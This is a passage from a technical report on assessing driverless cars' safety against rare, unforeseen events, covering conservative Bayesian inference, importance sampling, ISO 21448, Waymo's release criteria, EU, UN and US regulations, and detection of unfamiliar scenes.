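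The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the result depends on how finely the researchers divide the states. For a public set of 1,533 recordings, they started with 14 activities, then split these by sensor tilt to get 44 states, and again by movement intensity to get 78. The blind-spot mass rose with each split, although the data stayed the same. The 95% figure for the wrist sensors came from a particularly fine division, chosen to imitate everyday use. The close match with the hospital data may therefore be a coincidence.

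The paper's subtitle also calls the method a "Good-Turing framework", but for these results Pal and colleagues used each state's share of the sample as its probability, so a state that never appeared had a probability of zero. The 95% therefore describes states that were rare in the data and excludes any that were missing. A state with four examples is not necessarily a blind spot, since a learned system may generalise from similar states.

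They also propose a version that accounts for severity by multiplying each state's probability by a weight. In their illustration, a fall has a weight of 1.0 and walking 0.2. A vehicle company could weight known kinds of surprise the same way, but it would have no basis for weighting a kind that nobody has seen.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Unlike the failure-free formula, Bayesian inference takes into account what a company knew before the test. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But assessors can rarely justify a whole distribution. They may choose a convenient one, and its shape can determine the conclusion when the test produces few or no failures.

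Zhao and colleagues, including Lorenzo Strigini, adapted a method called conservative Bayesian inference to autonomous vehicles in 2019 and extended it in 2020. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design target". Infinitely many prior distributions fit this belief. The method finds the one that leads to the least confidence in the car after testing, and the assessor claims only that level of confidence.

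Let X be the unknown probability of a fatal event per mile, ε the design target and p the rate that the company wants to claim, where p is higher than ε. The assessor believes with probability θ that X is no higher than ε. They are also certain that X is no lower than some tiny limit, because a tyre can burst on a freeway even if the software is perfect. The theorem states that the worst prior allows only two rates. One of them, x₁, meets the target and has probability θ. The other, x₂, fails the claim and has probability 1 − θ. After k fatal events in n miles, the confidence that X is no higher than p is at least

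θx₁ᵏ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [θx₁ᵏ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − θ)x₂ᵏ(1 − x₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

If nobody has died, the worst case is a choice between a car that only just meets the target (x₁ = ε) and one that only just fails the claim (x₂ = p), since a clean record does least to separate these two. The formula becomes

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's question of how far a car must drive without a death to show it is as safe as a human driver. They set the design target at one hundredth of the human death rate. The table gives their results for starting confidences of 10% and 90%, and the other two rows follow from the same formula.

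| Confidence before the test that the car meets its target | Failure-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 49% | 275 million (the same as RAND's result) |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The required mileage is lower entirely because of the assessor's starting belief. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% already has odds of 9 to 1, so the 69 million miles only have to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1. An assessor who starts at 95% could approve the car without any road test.

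Suppose an assessor starts 90% confident that the car meets its target, and one death occurs during testing. By the same theorem, the assessor would need about 1.6 billion miles with no other death, compared with 435 million by RAND's formula. Under the worst prior for this case, a car that meets its target is practically perfect, so even one death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it. The result also depends on the lowest death rate that the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. With 10⁻¹² the requirement falls to about 920 million miles, and no road test could show which of these limits is right.

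The theorem never supports a claim stricter than the design target, however far the cars drive. Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. For example, the prior that gives the least confidence in a limit on the death rate may give an overly optimistic estimate of the average death rate.

### Where the starting belief comes from

In the example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car causes no more than about one death per nine billion miles. This belief has to cover every cause of death, including events that nobody has listed. If the argument is meant to limit the risk from such events, relying on this belief is close to assuming the conclusion.

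Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources of evidence, including the car's safe-stop subsystem, which engineers can verify by conventional methods if it does not rely on machine learning. Like an integrity rating, this verification is much weaker evidence that a traffic break will trigger the stop. Simulation can also raise confidence, but only about events the simulator includes.

They also suggest looking at the history of similar systems. If 100 earlier designs had passed the same checks and 90 of them had met the target, an assessor could reasonably start with 90% confidence that a new design would meet it too. This is the most promising kind of evidence about unknown events, because the history would include surprises that the earlier designers had missed. But very few driverless designs have reached large-scale service, and showing that even one of them met such a target would take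 about 27 billion miles without a death.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that how to support a strong enough prior belief "remains an unsolved problem". According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the method could reduce testing to a feasible level if confidence in the vehicle is already relatively high. For surprising events, the main difficulty is reaching that level of confidence. The method may be most useful for showing reviewers which number the argument depends on most, so that they can ask for the evidence behind it.

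A log of surprises seen only once can at least show that a company is overconfident. If nearly all of a fleet's last thousand surprises were new, the company would struggle to defend 90% confidence in such a demanding target, unless it could show that the car handles new surprises well.

### Correlated tests and missing detail

The theorem assumes that each mile is independent of the others. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt this. Their model has one probability that the software fails on a given run, and another that, after a failure, it fails again on the next run. If the second is higher, failures cluster.

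They found that with such doubts, a long enough clean record can reduce confidence in the car. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an assessor considers three possibilities:

- The car causes one death per ten billion miles (90% probability).
- It causes one per 100 million miles, independently of each other (9%).
- It causes one per 100 million miles on average, but all in rare conditions that a test is very likely to miss (1%).

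| Miles without a death | Confidence in the safer car |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 100 million | 95% |
| 1 billion | 98.8% |
| 10 billion | 97% |
| 50 billion | 38% |

A record with no deaths soon rules out the car that causes deaths independently of one another. But even the safer car would be expected to cause five deaths in 50 billion miles, so a record of that length with none is better explained by a car whose deaths all occur in rare conditions. This is a worst case because it leaves out the possibility that the car is much safer than its target, for which the assessor had no evidence before the test.

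No company is close to 50 billion miles, but doubts about independence can also limit confidence in a simpler system. Salako and Zhao consider a nuclear protection system that might contain no faults at all. Failure-free tests then raise confidence towards a ceiling instead of eventually lowering it. If an assessor starts out 70% confident that the system has no faults and has a 10% suspicion that failures cluster, the ceiling is 87.5%. To reach 95%, the assessor would need other kinds of evidence to reduce that suspicion to below 4%. For a car, this evidence might come from tests in many separate storms and power cuts.

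Missing detail in the records can also make a cautious calculation too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Whether the log records the type of failure makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it can make a very large difference after one failure. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An analysis that separates the two types of failure then requires about ten trillion more correct decisions to restore the assessor's confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis that combines them.

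If the assessor cannot rule out that one type of failure is practically impossible for a good monitor, no amount of further testing restores their confidence. The numbers are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert them into deaths per mile. A surprise log should record whether the car missed the surprise, recognised it but responded badly, or reacted to a surprise that wasn't there, instead of just recording a failure.

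### Moving evidence to a new setting

Companies rarely limit their vehicles to the places where they tested them. Koopman lists a change in surroundings as one thing that may invalidate earlier mileage. Discarding all of that mileage seems wasteful, but counting it in full assumes that nothing important has changed.

Zhao and colleagues (2020) asked how far a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city must drive in a second city to support a claim of human-level safety there. The answer depends on how confident the assessor is that the second city is no more dangerous. If the assessor is certain, the car needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the first city required, because the strong belief that the car meets its design target applied only to the first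 city and the assessor must instead rely on the weaker comparison between the cities.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses an assessor's starting beliefs about both the old and new settings. In its example, the same car moves from winter to summer driving in one city. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace about 120 summer ones.

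With 200 clean summer scenarios, the 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence from 84% to 90% that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. Further winter driving adds little, because the remaining doubt is about whether the winter results apply to summer. The calculation uses invented inputs, not fleet data. Its failure rates are also far higher than any acceptable rate of deaths, so the exchange of 1,000 scenarios for 120 is not a general rule.

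Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support the 90% by comparing how often adverse scenarios occur in winter (14% of the time) and in summer (9%). This is reasonable for conditions that engineers already know to be adverse, such as rain or darkness, but it does not work for hazards nobody has identified. For example, before Koopman's test car went to Australia, a comparison of rain, darkness and traffic would have missed kangaroos.

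### Rare-event simulation

A simulator can make rare events common. In plain random simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, the program draws each situation as often as it would occur in traffic, so it spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often and then corrects for having done so. Each simulated crash counts with a weight of

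(probability of the situation in normal traffic) / (probability of the situation in the altered simulation)

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the automated car crashes in 10% of those cases. The crash rate is then one per million encounters, so plain simulation would take about 500 million runs to produce 500 crashes. If half the simulated encounters are dangerous cut-ins, 10,000 runs produce about 500 crashes. Each crash is given a weight of 0.00002, which is the real frequency of dangerous cut-ins (0.00001) divided by their simulated frequency (0.5). Multiplying 500 crashes by this weight and dividing by 10,000 runs gives the same rate of one per million.

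The gain in this example is so large because the engineer already knows which situation to make common. With a complete driving system, the program has to find that situation. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used the method on a highway scenario and reported evaluation 2 to 20 times faster than plain random simulation.

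*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes tests of a commercial self-driving truck system in a simulated highway cut-in, with errors added to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Two search methods found rare failures by learning where failures were likely, while plain random simulation found none. The researchers then looked for patterns in the sensor errors that led to those failures. Such patterns could help engineers fix groups of failures at once.

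*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how often failures occur, rather than just find them, with a guaranteed margin of error from a limited number of simulation runs. The guarantee applies only to the failure rate in the simulation. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common on real roads as in the model, the estimated crash rate from them will be half the true rate, however many runs are done. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated models or detailed data.

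Because of these weights, importance sampling cannot measure the risk from events absent from its model. If the model gives an event a probability of zero, the program never draws it in normal simulation. For example, a simulator whose police cars always keep to their lanes will never produce a traffic break, however many times it runs. An engineer can add the event by hand, but its weight is still zero until somebody estimates how often it happens in traffic. The method is better suited to corner cases, which combine things the model already contains.

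A company could measure how much its simulator leaves out by trying to recreate each surprise from its road logs. If the simulator could not represent 30 of the last 100, a very low simulated crash rate would provide no evidence about nearly a third of the surprises its cars meet.

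## Unknown hazardous scenarios in standards, rules and release criteria, 2019–2026

A company must eventually decide whether to release a car that, however good its statistics, may still mishandle situations nobody has thought of. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, sets out a procedure for making that decision. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019, mainly for driver assistance systems. The full standard followed in 2022 and also covers driverless cars.

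### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For example, Koopman and Widen describe a crash in which a robotaxi was following a long articulated bus, which bends in the middle. The robotaxi's software detected both halves of the bus but tracked the front half and ignored the rear, and the car drove into the rear half.

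| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The team has tested ordinary buses, and the car follows them safely | The team knows that the car misjudges articulated buses |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered articulated buses, but the car would follow them safely | Nobody has considered articulated buses, and the car would hit one |

The bus crash presumably began as an unknown hazardous scenario. The investigation made it known, and a successful repair would make it harmless. Under ISO 21448, a team repeats this process until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. Even if the team finds most of the unknown scenarios, the rest could account for most of the risk.

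The standard's cycle has six main steps. The right-hand column imagines a team that thinks of articulated buses before launch.

| Step | What the engineers do | The bus example |
|---|---|---|
| Find triggering conditions | Look for circumstances in which the specification or the sensors could fall short | Ask what the software does when one vehicle looks like two |
| Change the design | Improve the system, or restrict where and when it drives | Make the software track both halves as one vehicle |
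| Test known scenarios | Check that the car now copes | Follow articulated buses round bends, on a track and in simulation |
| Search for unknown scenarios | Drive on public roads and try unplanned combinations in simulation | Discover that the car also misjudges a lorry with two trailers |
| Judge the residual risk | Compare the evidence with limits set in advance, then release the car or return to an earlier step | Decide whether the remaining errors with long vehicles are rare enough |
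| Monitor in the field | Watch for new triggering conditions and changes on the roads | Notice that the city has bought a new type of bus |

Searching for unknown scenarios is the hardest step, since neither simulation nor test driving will reveal most rare events. The standard therefore requires the team to argue that the hazardous scenarios it has not found pose a low enough risk, rather than to find every one.

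### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

An acceptance criterion and a validation target support the argument that an autonomous vehicle is safe. The criterion sets how much risk is tolerable, and the target sets what result would show that the vehicle meets the criterion.

Suppose a manufacturer worries that its car will brake hard for no reason and that the vehicle behind will run into it. The manufacturer decides to tolerate one injury from this cause per 100 million miles. It estimates that one needless hard stop in 200 injures someone, so the car may make one such stop per 500,000 miles. By the failure-free formula, the validation target at 95% confidence is 1.5 million miles without a needless hard stop. Testing for injuries directly would take 300 million miles. (The numbers are invented, and the saving depends entirely on the figure of one in 200, just as the worked budget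 for surprises depended on its assumed death rate.)

A target like this also covers causes that nobody has thought of. If the car brakes for steam from a manhole or a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van, the stop counts against the target even if the engineers had not listed that cause. ISO 21448 therefore deals with unknown triggering conditions better than a fixed set of test scenarios would, provided the test roads resemble the roads the car will use.

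But engineers must first recognise needless braking as a hazard. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. If a team has never listed "drives off with someone under the car" as a hazard, that behaviour has no acceptance criterion or validation target, and a million miles of faultless braking would not reveal it.

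### The criticism that the specification is never complete enough

Koopman and Widen acknowledge that ISO 21448 allows for gaps in the requirements and has teams find hazards through repeated experiment. But they object that it still rests on the assumption that a team can write a complete enough specification before deployment, which they think is doubtful for open roads.

The standard's phrase "complete enough" can fairly be read as allowing some unknown scenarios, as long as the risk from them is small, but showing that the risk is small can be difficult. A test fleet can reach the validation target for frequent, fairly harmless errors such as needless braking. For deaths from all causes, the fleet would have to drive at least 275 million miles without a death, even if the car only has to match human drivers. A company that has not driven that far must rely partly on judgement when it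 declares the residual risk acceptable.

Field monitoring answers part of the objection. If a hazardous scenario occurs once per 20 million miles, a test of 1.5 million miles has a 93% chance of missing it, but a commercial fleet that drives a million miles a day would encounter it about every three weeks. With good monitoring, the company should then be able to fix the problem after one or two occurrences. Monitoring cannot show that the release was justified, because the public has already faced the risk by the time the data arrive. It also helps much less if each occurrence has a different cause.

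Koopman and Widen also criticize ISO 21448 for generally assuming that losses will come mainly from crashes. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews, often without hitting anything. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents had injured anyone, but delaying a fire engine creates a risk. A car that stops whenever it cannot determine what to do might have few collisions and still endanger people this way.

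### Waymo's safety case and its twelve release criteria

Waymo published its approach to safety cases in 2023 and a more detailed account of how it approves releases two years later. The later paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes the company's safety case from its Safety Framework, the methods and decision rules that staff apply to each new release. In the safety case, Waymo documents and challenges those rules, and argues that if it applies the framework consistently, each release will be free of unreasonable risk.

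This is practical when software changes often, because Waymo does not have to build a new argument from scratch for every update. The argument is therefore largely about a process, and any blind spot in that process may carry over to each new release.

The 2023 approach covers three layers. The architectural layer includes the sensors, computers and base vehicle, the behavioural layer is the driving, and the operational layer includes remote assistance and maintenance. The approach also considers safety over time, from engineering practice during development, to staff predictions before a release, to growing confidence as the fleet drives. Certified safety experts inside the company who did not develop the framework write the safety case, and a separate internal reviewer checks it for bias.

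Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria for a release.

| Criterion | What Waymo evaluates |
|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Causes of hazards in all three layers, with a risk target for each cause |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its tests, and the risk from those that do not |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | How the car responds when other road users create a conflict, compared with a reference driver |
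| 5. Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human driving |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| 7. Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law, in tests and in service |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| 9. High severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injury, including unknown ones |
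| 10. Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each bug |
| 11. Risk management | Risks from missing or inadequate requirements |
| 12. Field safety | New sources of risk that appear in service |

The reference driver in Waymo's fourth criterion is a model of an unimpaired human who is always watching the conflict, a more demanding standard than an average driver. The sixth criterion partly addresses Koopman and Widen's complaint about harm other than crashes. It sets target rates for delays to other vehicles and for stops near high-speed routes, so a car cannot pass the review by stopping whenever it is unsure.

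### How Waymo judges unknown dangerous scenarios

The ninth criterion deals most directly with the unknown. It concerns what Waymo calls high injury potential scenarios and has three parts:

- **Coverage:** how much of the reasonably foreseeable set of such scenarios the evaluation includes.
- **Unknown scenarios:** a qualitative judgement of how confident staff are that they can minimise the number still undiscovered. Favarò and colleagues give the rate of discovery of new scenarios as an example of the evidence.
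- **Performance:** how the car would do in these scenarios, including whether it would crash and whether it would have contributed to the crash.

Waymo groups the scenarios by type of conflict and uses the results to find gaps in its coverage. Depending on the context, it may also set requirements for how the car behaves in key situations, whether the car starts the conflict or responds to one started by someone else.

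The discovery rate is a sensible thing to measure. It resembles the Good–Turing estimate, since both use the arrival of new kinds of event to judge how many remain. Suppose a fleet finds four new dangerous scenarios in its last 10 million miles. If conditions stay the same and the discoveries are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the underlying rate was below about nine per 10 million miles. If it then expands the service until the fleet drives 10 million miles a week, it should expect roughly four new scenarios a week at first. A discovery rate that seems low during a pilot can therefore be high for a large fleet. (A scenario with high injury potential need not injure anyone when it first occurs.)

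A falling rate of surprises does not necessarily mean that few unknown scenarios remain. Staff may be reviewing fewer recordings or sorting events too broadly, for example by filing a police traffic break under "slow vehicle ahead". The common scenarios may also have already been found while many rare ones have not.

Waymo's ninth criterion raises a similar concern. It gives priority to scenarios whose frequency within their group exceeds a cut-off, which Favarò and colleagues give only as "X%". Suppose that in one group, five scenarios each account for 10% of events and 250 others each account for 0.2%. A cut-off of 1% would prioritise only the first five, leaving half of the events in lower-priority scenarios. Prioritising common problems is reasonable when time is short, but in a heavy-tailed distribution the lower-priority half could contain much of the danger. Other criteria may pick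 up some of these events, but without the value of X, nobody outside Waymo can tell how much the cut-off leaves out.

Several of those other criteria also help the company notice and deal with surprises. The eleventh calls for comparing what the car should do with what it does, or would do, on the road or in simulation, to find missing requirements, which are close to what Koopman defines as surprises. If a risk stays above "very low" after the engineers have reduced it, staff must track it as an "escalated issue" with a deadline. The third criterion also allows new requirements based on evidence from other methods, and the twelfth allows staff to suspend part or all of the service when a new danger appears. But none of the twelve criteria, as published, limits the combined risk from all surprises.

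### Judging the total without adding it up

Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets for the criteria, though they cite other papers that explain how Waymo sets some of them. They think industry and regulators should first agree on which measurements to use, and then on minimum benchmarks. They also say that a fully quantitative sum of the risks from many sources is "not currently achievable". Waymo's reviewers instead consider all twelve results together and make a qualitative judgement.

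Waymo's qualitative judgement of total risk conflicts with a numerical risk budget and with UL 4600's recommendation to add up the risks. It has a reasonable basis, because a collision rate, a list of untested requirements and an assessment of how hard the car is to hack have no common unit, and false precision could be worse than an honest judgement. But a qualitative total makes it hard to detect when each risk looks acceptable but the combined risk is too high.

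The fifth criterion compares a predicted rate with human driving. The prediction combines collisions, near-collisions, and simulations of how those events could have gone. An unfamiliar event is counted once it causes a collision or a near-collision that staff recognise. Events the fleet has not yet met are left out, so the prediction is least reliable for the surprising events this report covers.

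Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder for staff to relax a limit after seeing a disappointing result. The specialists responsible for each method recommend targets and report on the release. A committee of senior leaders reviews their reports, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked whole deployments.

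The board can also approve a release with restrictions. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, limit the fleet's total mileage or divide the miles among cities according to how well Waymo understands each one. A mileage limit reduces the harm an unknown problem can do, but a small release will also miss many of the rarer surprises.

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, publishes its safety case framework as a tree of claims. The main claims are that the vehicle is proficient in normal driving, fails safely, improves continuously and is resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. A surprise would probably fall under proficiency before anyone had noticed it, and under continuous improvement once the company had identified it as a safety issue. The public tree includes the claims but not the evidence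 or thresholds behind them. Waymo's account gives more detail on how staff look for unknown scenarios, but neither company has published enough for an outsider to check how much risk from surprises it accepts.

### European rules and "reasonably foreseeable" events

A company can choose how to apply an ISO standard, but it needs legal permission to put its cars on the road. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems, but it is not itself a law.

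The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. Its definition of "critical scenarios" includes edge cases, which it describes as "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". However, the car only has to be able to drive in critical scenarios that are "reasonably foreseeable" and within its operational design domain.

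Whether an event is foreseeable depends on how one describes it. According to Koopman and Widen, the company whose robotaxi dragged the pedestrian tried to portray the event as an unforeseeable freak accident. The exact sequence was unusual, but a team could foresee that a person who has just been hit by a car may well be near it or under it, without imagining how the person got there. Similarly, the EU rules require the car to interact safely with law enforcement agents, so an unfamiliar police manoeuvre such as a traffic break falls within a category that the manufacturer had to consider.

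A general rule can still fail to cover a particular danger. After an accident, the EU rules require the system to aim to stop the vehicle and reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable, stationary state that reduces the risk of a crash, and to look for the safest possible place to stop. Pulling over to the roadside could appear to satisfy this, but it would be wrong if someone were trapped under the vehicle, and software that has no information about that person cannot judge which place is safest.

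The regulation also sets a test for overall risk, which counts unforeseen crashes along with all others. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This makes the absence of unreasonable risk close to a positive risk balance.

Manufacturers must define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them, as in ISO 21448. A footnote gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation but allows other measures. At 25 miles per hour, this is four deaths per billion miles, the same as the limit in the worked budget for surprises. Demonstrating that a car meets this limit through driving alone would take about 30 million failure-free hours. The manufacturer's documentation must also explain how the car stays safe when conditions exceed its operating domain, and report the uncertainty of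 the test results. The uncertainty requirement gives an approval authority a reason to ask how much the tests could have missed.

The EU's small-series scheme also limits how many cars can encounter surprising events, because a manufacturer can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the way for lifting this limit, beginning with cars that park themselves. For these cars, it sets a maximum speed of 30 km/h and requires the operating manual to include "strategies in case of unexpected incidents". This requirement applies only to slow driving in parking areas, and its wording does not specify how well the strategies must work.

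Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". That provision sets no separate limit for unforeseen events. A careful human driver who had never seen a traffic break would still slow down, so the comparison could be demanding if an assessor applied it to unfamiliar situations as well as to average crash rates.

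### The UN rules and the position in the United States

UN vehicle regulators adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries regulate cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that require official approval, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

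Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and they had six months to object. Regulation No. 185 will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. The global technical regulation does not automatically become national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country must begin its own process for adopting all or part of it, and may conclude that it cannot.

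Both versions rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the January draft of the global regulation did not prescribe a single performance number. This approach suits surprising events in one respect, because a regulator cannot write a pass-or-fail test for an event that nobody has imagined. But the regulator must then judge whether the manufacturer's argument is good enough, which is difficult.

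The draft required a car to be free from unreasonable safety risks and to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". It covered normal, critical and failure situations, as well as what the car does at the edge of its operating domain. It also contained a stricter rule, that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association, objected that no system could meet this absolute rule, because sensors can be blocked, road users are unpredictable and some events are beyond anyone's control. It asked American regulators to use the standard of unreasonable risk instead.

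The objection has merit for surprises, because no amount of testing could prove in advance that a car will never cause a collision, and a company could not honestly claim this in its safety case. But an absolute rule prevents a company from excusing a crash by saying that nobody foresaw the cause. The draft also required the car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directed otherwise. A specific requirement like this can deal with a danger that the general ones miss, since it would rule out pulling over with a pedestrian underneath the car. The Alliance pointed out that in some places such an agent may take a long time to arrive.

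Consumer Reports (2026), a product-testing and consumer advocacy organisation, supported the draft's safety case requirement but feared that it could become a paperwork exercise. It wanted independent experts or NHTSA to assess the manufacturers' claims. The Alliance, by contrast, argued that rules about internal processes go beyond the traditional scope of American safety standards and that outside review would not remove the subjectivity. Both wanted objective criteria for the comparison with a competent and careful driver. Without such criteria, a manufacturer and a regulator judging the same response to a strange event could disagree about what a careful driver would have done.

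The rules also require reports after deployment, which should reveal unforeseen events. Consumer Reports asked that any American version of the rules require a record of whether the car was outside its operating domain, whether it used remote assistance, and how many miles the fleet had driven. Regulators could then begin to calculate how often surprises occur, instead of just counting crashes.

The European Commission presented research on possible warning measures to the UN working group in October 2026. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the study used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the data came from human drivers, the measure may predict automated cars' crashes less well.

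At the same meeting, Japan warned that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure in a single-model, end-to-end driving system or find its root cause. This would also obstruct the ISO 21448 cycle, since engineers who cannot identify the triggering condition do not know which other scenarios to test. Japan proposed discussing whether such systems need their own requirements. Britain submitted a list of inconsistencies in Regulation No. 185, including requirements with no specific provision for assessing them.

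US federal oversight still relies mainly on manufacturers' self-certification, followed by investigations and recalls when defects appear. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed a possible chapter on safety cases, with public comments open until July 2027. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict fleets, which gives it much the same controls that Waymo's Safety Board uses to limit harm from unknown problems, but the department does not profit from expanding the service.

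## Recognising a surprise and responding safely, 2023–2026

A standard can require a car to cope with the unexpected, but the car and its remote staff still have to do it on the road. They need two abilities: noticing that a situation is unfamiliar, and doing something safe about it. Suppose the car misses a share m of surprises and responds unsafely to a share r of those it notices. If every missed surprise goes unhandled, the share it fails to handle is

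q = m + (1 − m)r

The worked budget for surprises multiplied their frequency, the share left unhandled (q) and the chance of a death. It allowed q to be at most 1%. A car that fails to recognise 0.5% of surprises can therefore respond badly to only about 0.5% of the rest. If it fails to recognise 5%, it exceeds the limit even with a perfect response to the others, unless most of the missed surprises happen to end safely.

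### Why learned systems can be confident and wrong

Many perception systems include a classifier, a network that gives each possible label a score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100%. With two labels scoring a and b, the confidence in the first is usually

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Suppose the labels are "road sign" and "person", and nearly every yellow object in the training data was a sign. Someone in a yellow raincoat might score 6 as a sign and 2 as a person. The formula then gives 98% confidence that the person is a sign. If a brighter coat doubled both scores, the confidence would rise to 99.97%. The formula compares the scores with each other and does not measure whether the training data contained anything like this picture.

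Koopman distinguishes two ways an input can fall outside the training data. If a dataset contains only dry and wet roads, a frozen road is far from anything in it. A damp road lies between the two groups, and a learned system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. He says that getting a robotaxi to detect when it should request help is far from a solved problem, because machine learning tends to be over-confident on edge cases.

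### Detecting unfamiliar situations

One kind of detector measures how far a new input is from the training data and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. It should detect the frozen road more easily than the damp one. It may also miss an unusual combination of familiar things, such as a construction worker holding an ordinary stop sign.

Another kind looks for disagreement, either between sensors, as Diaz and Woon proposed, or between separately trained networks. Networks that agree on familiar scenes may give different answers on a strange one. But networks trained on the same data can fail on the same scenes, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

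Either kind of detector can raise far too many false alarms. A detector that checks the scene once a second and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary scenes would raise about 36 false alarms per hour. If the car averages 25 miles per hour and meets one surprise per 10,000 miles, that is 14,400 false alarms for every real surprise. Even if the detector catches 95% of surprises, it still misses too many for the worked budget. The car could slow slightly at each alarm, but it could not stop or call a person each time.

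Outsiders cannot calculate these error rates for any of the main American fleets. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to say how often remote staff help their cars. Even that figure would only count requests for help, without showing which were necessary or how many surprises the cars missed.

### Safe-envelope checkers

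A safe-envelope checker avoids the question of whether a scene is familiar. It is a separate, simpler program that works out which movements are safe under stated assumptions and overrides the main software if it plans anything else. For a stationary obstacle, the car needs a clear distance of at least

vt + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car at 25 miles per hour needs about 14.5 metres. If the sensors can confirm only 15 metres of empty road, the checker holds the car to roughly that speed. It does not matter whether the object beyond is a person, a sofa or something the classifier has never seen.

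The guarantee depends on the sensors detecting empty space correctly and on other road users moving as the checker assumes. It also covers only collisions. In a traffic break, for example, a car could pass the zigzagging patrol cars without coming within stopping distance of any of them. The checker might allow this even though the officers were holding traffic back from a danger farther ahead.

### Slowing, stopping, pulling over and asking for help

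*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) proposed writing some driving rules in general terms, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Engineers would separately define which sensor readings count as not understanding and what slowing down means for each machine. A factory vehicle might stop at once, while a car on a highway would only reduce its speed.

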